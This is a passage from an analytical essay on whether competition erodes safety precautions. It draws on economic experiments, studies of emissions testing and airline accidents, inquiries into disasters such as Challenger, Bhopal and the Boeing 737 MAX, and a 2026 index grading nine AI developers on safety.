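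When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, a player scores more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player scores more by doing what the rival does, so players will develop safely only if they trust the rival to do the same. A player can also exploit a rival who is always safe, because one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, playing one unsafe round against such a rival earns an average of about 103 points.

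From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general willingness to gamble, which they measured separately, would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The drop from 64 to 56 per cent may come from differences between the groups rather than from the change in risk. They recruited the group with the 10 per cent risk last, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with the 60 per cent risk. Once they allowed for such differences, they could not distinguish the effect of the maximum risk from chance.

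Their main findings come from analyses they chose after seeing these results, which makes a fluke more likely. In those analyses, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would then be unsafe about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. In the model they had registered in advance, however, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance.

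The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, although the paper is named after this effect. In one model, if both players had just been safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. In the same model, if a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, a lead appeared to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

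No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry. Some players may have gambled for fun or misjudged the odds, and they might have done the same without a rival. To measure the effect of rivalry, the experimenters would need a group that could earn the same prize without having to beat anyone.

Because the stakes were small, the experiment is a better guide to how people react to a rival than to how strongly they react. If people copy a stranger's unsafe choices when only £2 is at stake, competition can spread risk-taking without investors, threatened jobs or a reckless company culture. But the figure of 56 per cent can't be used to predict how often a company would skip a test, because companies decide over weeks or months, after argument among people with different interests, and have much more to win and lose. In the game, a setback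 hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI company could be more reckless than these players because others would bear most of the harm, or more careful because people could die.

### What role-players show

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about advanced AI, players act as the leaders of states and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running the game. Over those years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk, and their games focused more on racing and the difficulty of coordinating. Perhaps people who understand AI see that these are the hard problems, or perhaps they have read that AI companies race and act out what they have read. To tell which, the organisers would need similar players who had never heard of an AI race.

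The players, most of them from the United States and Europe, were also much more comfortable playing Western leaders than the Chinese government or Chinese AI companies. The organisers were not sure that the more confident performances were more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

When such a player makes a Chinese company reckless, we learn what the player believes about Chinese companies. That is still useful, because in several of the race models a developer that merely expects its rival to race will race too. Exercises of this kind can also bring up moves that a theorist had not thought of, but they are very weak evidence of how often real leaders would make those moves.

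### Scientists in a hurry

Scientists compete to publish first, and in structural biology outsiders can measure the quality of their work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. The archive includes quality scores for each structure, such as how finely it resolves the protein's details. To measure how much the scientists stood to gain from each structure, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations it would attract, using facts the scientists would have known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

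They then compared structures near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th):

- The chance that two teams were racing to publish the same structure was about 10 per cent near the top and 6 per cent near the bottom.
- Teams finished the more valuable structures about two and a half months sooner.
- The quality of the more valuable structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would take an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

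The drop in quality may occur because careless scientists are drawn to famous problems. To test this, Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist. The drop was still about three quarters as large, so most of it came from scientists doing worse work when the potential reward was bigger.

Another possibility is that valuable proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to care about being first, and only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal. Their work was about as good as that of other laboratories on the least valuable proteins. Quality fell in both on more valuable proteins, but by 0.4 standard deviations more in the other laboratories. If difficulty affects both equally, competition explains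 more than half of the total drop.

This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to a test of rivalry, but it is imperfect. The genomics groups credit almost twice as many people per structure. They may also care somewhat about being first, in which case the effect of competition is larger than 0.4. A simpler comparison gives less support, since structures that had actually been in a race were hardly any worse than the rest. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that the archive's record of races is a poor measure of that fear.

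They tested the effect of fear more directly with a survey, which 309 of about 3,000 structural biologists completed. Each imagined a project, and a random half learned that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, while the rest learned that this was unlikely. Scientists with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But they planned only slightly fewer checks, and their overall score for care was 3.4 per cent lower. If the answers are honest, a checklist inspection would find little difference between the two groups' work, even though those with a rival would finish in about two thirds of the time.

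The rewards for winning these races are moderate. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) that teams that lose are only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although they get less attention. The damage is also mostly reversible, whereas the damage from an AI catastrophe might not be. Later teams usually produce a better structure, at a cost of about $120,000 each time, and Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

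### Customers who want a lenient test

The owner of a car with a faulty engine would prefer a lenient emissions test, whereas a biologist in a hurry would still prefer a good structure to a bad one. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. The test costs $11 or $27, while a loyal customer may spend thousands of dollars on repairs. Owners whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year.

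*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted each station's rivals within a fifth of a mile and allowed for each car's model, age and mileage. About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so for every hundred cars that should have failed, roughly one more passed.

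The effect is small, but it varies as one would expect if competition were the cause. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Rivals also did not affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. New stations, 40 per cent of which closed within a year, responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones.

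The effect of competition also depended on how easily a mechanic could cheat. Clearing a car's computer just before the test can hide a fault, but stricter rules made this harder on cars from 2001 onwards. Extra rivals had almost no effect on those cars, while the effect on older cars was nearly three times the average.

Rivals within a fifth of a mile account for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates, mostly from an older kind of test, that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. Competition may still contribute to the rest, because a garage with no rival that close can lose customers to one a mile away.

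Carmakers also cheated more where competition was fiercer, according to research described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The research used emissions on the road because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that recognised a laboratory test.

### Airlines short of money

Airline passengers want inspectors to be strict, but airlines also need money to maintain aircraft and train crews, and competition can leave them with less of it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

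The relationship between profits and accidents was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it cannot exist only because good managers both make money and avoid accidents. It was strongest for small airlines. For the largest, she found no clear effect, possibly because federal safety inspectors gave them less freedom to economise.

But Rose measured profits, and an airline can lose money for reasons unrelated to its rivals. The deregulation of 1978 is a better test of competition. Until then, the government had suppressed competition on fares, and Rose's review of the research describes the fear that the airlines' good safety record had depended on this. Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, though her data could have missed a small one because accidents are rare. Federal safety rules also remained in place, so the result only covers competition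 between airlines that were still being inspected.

Poorer airlines may not always be more dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. Perhaps managers economise most when a small saving would reach the target. A company without rivals can also have a profit target, so this could be carelessness not caused by competition.

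### When competition lowers care, and whether AI fits

Competition can also improve what customers get. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Olivares and Cachon, which found that car dealers with more competitors kept more cars in stock, an effect that continued up to the eighth competitor. Other studies they cite link competition to punctual delivery and better health outcomes, although some factories and retailers hold less stock when they have more rivals.

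Competition gives customers more of what they want, both at car dealers and at emissions inspection garages. A car buyer can see at once whether a dealer has the right model, and can go elsewhere if not. The owner of a polluting car can also see whether a garage has passed it, but the people who breathe the exhaust are not the garage's customers. Competition can therefore harm others even when customers can see what they are getting. Airline passengers do bear the harm of a crash, but they know less about maintenance than the airline does.

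Competition should make developers more careful about faults that customers can detect, as it does in Tsoy's model of travel agencies with chatbots. A company that uses an AI model to write software will soon notice if the code doesn't work, and can switch to another developer. Competition is less likely to reduce catastrophic risk, because customers cannot easily tell whether a developer spent eight weeks on a safety test or four, and most of the victims of a disaster would be other people. A customer may even prefer the less cautious developer if its model arrives sooner or refuses fewer requests.

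Developers also have a lot of freedom in how they test their own models. New York's mechanics had less, and competition affected their results mainly on the cars where cheating was easy. The stricter rules for newer cars are encouraging because they removed most of the effect of competition without removing any competitors. The airlines' record after 1978 also suggests that outside inspection can protect safety in a more competitive market, but supervision of AI developers is much newer and less tested than airline supervision was by then.

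AI development therefore meets most of the conditions under which competition has lowered care elsewhere: speed is rewarded, outsiders cannot easily see the precautions, and much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The size of the effect is much less certain. The measured effects are mostly modest and concern everyday quality rather than disasters. An airline in Rose's data had a fatal accident only about once every six years, so she relied mainly on accidents of all kinds, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A small average decline in care might also do no harm for years and then remove the one check that would have prevented a disaster. To find out whether that has happened, investigators have to examine disasters one at a time.

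## What investigations of disasters in other technologies found

Disaster inquiries can use evidence that statistical studies lack, such as internal memos, test records and sworn testimony about who knew what. Many of the organisations they examined had skilled staff and detailed safety rules. There are several theories of how such organisations fail, and they differ on how much being more careful would have helped.

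### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

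Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in technologies with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where a fault spreads too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening and stop it.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that Perrow also distrusted backup equipment because it adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Backups help most when faults are independent. If two seals each fail independently once in a hundred uses, both will fail together only once in 10,000 uses. But if cold weather stiffens both seals, they may fail together almost once in a hundred uses.

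If Perrow is right, careful developers without rivals will still have disasters. But even the accident at Three Mile Island could have been foreseen. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned his colleagues about it, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

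Leveson and her co-authors also point out that accident rates do not fit Perrow's theory. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing among the safer industries, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, and to that extent his classification can't be evidence that complexity causes accidents.

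The idea is more useful for particular designs than for whole industries. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Testing the legs and the software separately would have found nothing wrong, but someone who considered them together could have predicted the crash.

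### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying groups that do dangerous work and rarely fail, such as air traffic controllers and crews that land jets on aircraft carriers. They called these groups high-reliability organisations. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from this school, the groups interested researchers partly because they cannot learn by trial and error, since a first error might be fatal.

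These organisations worry constantly about small failures, and in an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If other organisations could copy these habits, most disasters would count as the result of carelessness.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that other industries could become as safe as air traffic control and aircraft carriers by copying how they work. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers watched them in peacetime, when a captain can easily cancel flights in bad weather. By the researchers' own description, people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and the technology changes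 slowly. These conditions don't hold for a frontier AI developer, which is in a hurry to sell a new technology that it only partly understands.

The best record that Leveson and her co-authors found belongs to a US Navy programme that protects submarines against flooding. In 45 years, no submarine in the programme was lost to hull failure. But the programme had a narrow aim, and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business.

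They also simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon and go on to Mars. In the simulation, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo so much work. Early attention to safety saved both time and money. If software projects resemble this simulation, some of the shortcuts that developers take for fear of their rivals save them almost no time, contrary to the assumption in the race models.

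### Drift towards the limit of safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, thought that organisations approach disaster gradually. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people at work as moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if they cross the first, staff have more work than they can manage if they cross the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to push the organisation towards the third boundary.

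Because a dangerous plant has several layers of protection, losing one has no visible effect, and often nobody notices. A maintenance team might drop an inspection because an alarm would catch the fault, unaware that another department has stopped testing the alarm for reasons that also look sensible to the people there.

Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. A crew member had failed to close the doors, but people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had already made the ferry easier to capsize or rushed its crew. Rasmussen argues that in such a system, preventing one slip only means that another will cause an accident later.

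*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but it isn't independent evidence, because the simulation is based on his assumptions about the pressures.

Rasmussen blames an "aggressive, competitive environment" for the drift and says that court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl support him. Chernobyl is a strange example, because the reactor belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial competitors. Managers can be under pressure to produce more or spend less even without a rival, and workers look for easier methods whether or not their employer has competition. Evidence of drift is therefore not enough to show that rivalry caused it.

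### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned before the launch that cold weather put the O-rings at risk.

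On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone to wait until the O-rings had warmed to 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was about 30°F lower. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) describes what followed, drawing on a memoir by Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol engineer. NASA's managers objected angrily, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. An executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch, although none of its engineers had spoken in favour of it.

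After the *Challenger* disaster, many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) calls this the "amoral calculator" theory. It holds that managers under competitive pressure break a rule when the gain outweighs the likely penalty. If the theory were true of *Challenger*, NASA's files should show managers breaking safety rules and hiding a danger they recognised. The managers had a motive, because the shuttle programme depended on income from launching commercial satellites.

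Vaughan, a sociologist with access to more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even where a presidential commission thought they had broken them. She concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

Vaughan's explanation begins nearly ten years before the launch. The engineers had not expected any damage to the boosters' joints. When damage occurred, they looked for a local cause, corrected it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters. When there was more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted and accepted slightly more. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a departure from the design until it no longer looks like a warning.

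Senior officials reviewed every launch, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on what each part's engineers told them. Concern about cost and schedule also discouraged the engineers from stopping flights long enough to run more tests. Production pressure therefore matters in Vaughan's account too, but it worked by changing what seemed reasonable. According to her, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the telephone conference expecting further damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe.

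Vaughan's critics think that this lets the managers off too lightly. Six months before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026). Ethics Unwrapped, an educational website of the University of Texas, points out that nobody told the astronauts about the O-ring problem. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues against Vaughan using her own evidence that NASA's leaders cut spending on safety tests and deliberately weakened the agency's internal safety system. Allinson thinks nobody can call this a mistake. He adds that NASA had chosen Thiokol's booster although its engineering ranked last of the four designs submitted.

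Allinson also attacks how NASA estimated risk. Its managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, estimated 1 in 100 from past performance. Under the Hand rule, whether the launch was careless depends on which estimate is used. Suppose that waiting for warmer weather would have cost $1 million and halved the risk, and that the loss of the shuttle and its crew is valued at $3 billion. The delay would then have been worth $15 million on Feynman's estimate, but only $15,000 on the managers' estimate.

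The answer on the care test is yes whether Vaughan or her critics are right, because the engineers had proposed a cheap, available precaution and the managers rejected it. Vaughan's study shows how people can leave out a precaution while believing they are being careful.

It is harder to tell whether competition contributed to the Challenger disaster. NASA was considering buying boosters from a second supplier and had delayed signing a new contract with Thiokol. *O-rings and production pressure* estimates that Thiokol could have lost more than $1 billion, and concludes that Thiokol's executives put business first. But Thiokol's immediate problem was a dissatisfied customer, and NASA had promised Congress frequent flights at low cost. An agency with no competitors might have made the same promise.

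### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The two reacted violently, and about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped over the city. The gas killed several thousand people within days and injured hundreds of thousands. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company.

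The factory had equipment for this danger, but most of it was out of use. Managers had shut down the refrigeration system that kept the tank cold to slow any reaction. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, was on standby. The flare tower, which burned off gas, was awaiting repairs to a pipe. In 1982 a safety team from the American parent company had warned of a possible toxic release.

Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled worker, who it said had connected a water hose to the tank. Others think the water came from workers washing out pipes nearby. The dispute matters for deciding who was guilty, but it hardly affects the care test. A factory that stores tonnes of a poison needs working protection against both sabotage and accidents. The plant could also have stored less. Other manufacturers made the same pesticide without keeping any methyl isocyanate, although their process cost more.

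Known precautions would have prevented the Bhopal disaster or made it much smaller, so the answer is yes on the care test and no on the knowledge test. Rasmussen counts Bhopal among the accidents that competition caused, and the factory was losing money and cutting costs. But its sales were poor partly because drought and debt had left farmers unable to buy pesticide, and a monopolist with poor sales would also have looked for savings.

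### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Some disasters happen after a product has passed its safety tests. In April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that a large trial had succeeded. Some batches from one of its five suppliers, Cutter Laboratories in California, contained live virus. The virus gave tens of thousands of children mild polio, paralysed roughly 200 people and killed ten. Many of those paralysed had caught it from a vaccinated child.

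The manufacturers killed the virus with formaldehyde. Salk expected the chemical to destroy the same fraction of the remaining virus every hour, so a company could measure the early decline and calculate how long to continue. In Cutter's tanks, however, some virus was inside clumps of debris that the formaldehyde penetrated slowly, so the decline levelled off and live virus remained after the calculated time.

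The final safety test was unlikely to find the few particles that were left. If a batch contains an average of c live particles per litre, the chance that a sample of v litres contains none is

e^(−cv).

Suppose a 500-litre batch contains 100 live particles, or one in every five litres. A half-litre sample will contain none of them about 90 per cent of the time. Yet the batch makes 500,000 one-millilitre injections, and about 100 of those will contain a live particle.

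The evidence on whether Cutter was careless is mixed. In 1958 a California jury decided that the company had not been negligent, but still had to pay damages because it had sold the vaccine as safe. Cutter had followed the government's testing rules. But it had also found live virus in about a third of its batches, which gave it reason to suspect the ones that passed. It threw the bad batches away without telling the government, which had not required companies to report failures. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also seen monkeys become paralysed after she injected them with Cutter's vaccine. She told her superior, but the committee that advised on the licence never heard about it.

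The result of the knowledge test is also mixed. Nobody fully understood how the clumps protected the virus, but both Cutter and the government had evidence that something was wrong. Rivalry probably mattered little. The main reason for the hurry was that parents and officials wanted children protected before summer, the polio season. A single manufacturer would have been under the same pressure, so haste does not always come from greed or competition.

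### The Castle Bravo nuclear test, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it exploded with the force of 15 million. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and one died that September.

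The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron:

n + ⁷Li → ³H + ⁴He + n.

The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb's casing.

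Of these cases, the size of the explosion comes closest to being the result of ignorance alone. The designers did not know that their calculation left out an important reaction, and they had neglected no known precaution in making it. But a suitable laboratory measurement would have revealed the reaction, and a programme in less of a hurry might have made one.

The size of the explosion was only one cause of the harm to people. Before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing towards the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. The commanders went ahead. They had not moved the islanders away, although the United States had done so for its nuclear tests in 1946. Waiting for better winds or moving the islanders would have prevented much of the exposure, even though the explosion was larger than predicted.

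The United States might never have built such a bomb without the Soviet Union as a rival, so in that sense rivalry was a cause of the disaster. But if it had run the same test for some other reason, its physicists would probably have made the same mistake about lithium. Whether rivalry counts as a cause can therefore depend on whether one imagines the same project without the hurry or no project at all.

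### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The most detailed American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

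Boeing had known of the danger. In 2016 an employee raised concerns internally about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activations. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not pass on that result, and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The answer is clearly yes on the care test and clearly no on the knowledge test, especially for the second crash.

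The airlines may have contributed too. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit showed the crew how to cut power to the system that MCAS was controlling. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with the rules. The House committee replied that the rules were inadequate if a model that complied with them could crash twice in five months. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. One of them raised concerns in 2016 but did not report them to the agency. In a later survey, 43 per cent of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

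The evidence of rivalry is stronger for the 737 MAX than for the other commercial cases. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, one of its most loyal customers, decided to order Airbus's A320neo. Boeing then chose to put new engines on the 737, which was quicker. Without Airbus, Boeing might not have developed the MAX or MCAS. Rivalry may also have affected what Boeing disclosed. Its staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. Extra training would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines.

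Other signs of pressure are more ambiguous. A countdown clock is evidence of a deadline, which an organisation may set for many reasons. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that senior managers at Boeing put countdown clocks in conference rooms. But according to Leveson and her co-authors, before NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, it gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. NASA had no competitor on that project, which it was working on with other countries' space agencies.

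### The verdicts together

The table treats the size of the Castle Bravo explosion separately from the exposure of people to its fallout, because the answers differ.

| Disaster | Care test | Rivalry test | Knowledge test | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Yes | Doubtful | No | Whether the managers recognised the danger |
| Bhopal | Yes | Doubtful | No | How the water got in, and why the factory was losing money |
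| Cutter vaccine | Disputed | Probably no | Partly | Whether following the government's rules was enough |
| Castle Bravo: size of explosion | Probably no | Yes, if there would have been no test | Yes, if the test had gone ahead anyway | Whether a slower programme would have measured the reaction |
| Castle Bravo: exposure of people | Yes, for much of it | Yes, if there would have been no test | Mostly no | How much harm a smaller explosion would have done |
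| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Probably yes | No | How much of the cost-cutting came from competition with Airbus |

Carelessness explains more of these five disasters than competition does. Precautions that somebody had already thought of would have prevented or reduced the harm in most of them, and perhaps in all. Competition is a strong explanation only for the 737 MAX and, in a different sense, for Castle Bravo. But the five disasters are not a random sample, and the ways people choose and investigate disasters favour some explanations over others.

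### What disasters hide

Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that mattered, but the people involved had to find them among many that did not. Boisjoly's memo now seems to predict the disaster, but NASA's reviewers were receiving reports on thousands of components. Rasmussen adds that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, even in nuclear power stations, because the instructions do not fit every situation. An investigator can therefore find somebody who broke a rule after any accident.

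An omission found after a disaster may not have caused it. If 900 of 1,000 factories omit some precaution, and 1 per cent of each group explodes, nine of the ten explosions will occur at factories that omitted the precaution, even though it made no difference. To learn whether the precaution matters, investigators also have to look at the factories that did not explode.

NASA's engineers made a similar mistake before the *Challenger* disaster. When they discussed temperature, they concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those flights had launched in cold weather and some in warm, so the pattern was unclear. It becomes obvious when the undamaged flights are included. O-rings were damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Vaughan reports that two investigators, neither of them an engineer, did this analysis after the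 disaster.

Records from before a disaster reduce the problem of hindsight. The Boeing test pilot called his result catastrophic before anyone had died, and Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay before the launch. These records are better evidence of carelessness than an expert's later opinion that the danger was obvious. A known mechanism also helps, because it is clear without statistics that a refrigerator can't cool a tank when it is switched off.

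Studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite bias, because they start with organisations that succeeded. Leveson and colleagues argue that a good safety record does not prove that an organisation's habits produced it. Other organisations may have had the same habits and failed, and the researchers would not have studied them.

Hindsight probably leads investigators to underestimate how often disasters result from ignorance. Once a disaster has revealed a new way of failing, textbooks cover it, and people find it hard to imagine not knowing about it. Investigators may also miss the role of competition, which leaves fewer traces in a company's files than a missed inspection does. But they can also overstate that role, since almost every organisation has deadlines and budgets, and an investigator who looks for commercial pressure will find some.

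Studying only disasters can't show how often pressure leads to carelessness, because it leaves out the organisations that resisted the pressure. A better comparison would include several companies that faced the same rivals at the same time, whether or not anything went wrong.

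## How AI developers under the same competition differ

The largest AI developers sell similar models to the same customers, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and watch each other's launches. If competition alone determined their precautions, those precautions would be much the same. Those who blame carelessness can therefore argue that competition did not force a company to skip a test if a rival under the same pressure ran it.

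The difference in precautions between AI companies doesn't show how much competition lowers precautions at all of them. Suppose that without rivals, one company, Alder, would test each model for eight weeks and another, Birch, would test for four. Competition then takes two weeks from each, so Alder tests for six weeks and Birch for two. An outsider sees a four-week gap, which comes entirely from differences between the companies, but can't see the two weeks that each has lost.

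### Grades for nine developers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most management of AI risk is still voluntary, which leaves companies plenty of room to differ. The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

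Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table gives the overall results and four of the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
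|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

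Anthropic and Mistral are more than two full letter grades apart. The three companies that failed come from the United States, China and Europe, so nationality does not explain the gap. Some of the missing precautions would take little effort. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for staff who want to report dangers, and four of the nine companies have no safety framework. A company can write a reporting policy without delaying a launch, so competition is a poor explanation for not having one.

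Companies facing the same rivals have also moved in opposite directions on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave xAI a score of 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Six months later, xAI's score had fallen by about half a point and Meta's had risen by a fifth of a point. Part of xAI's fall may be due to how the institute scores companies, since it had added an indicator for major safety incidents and xAI had stopped answering its survey.

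The companies are more alike in their weaknesses. No company ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, for the models in the 2026 index. Almost none obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. The companies differ least in existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophe, where the best grade was a D+. This domain covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

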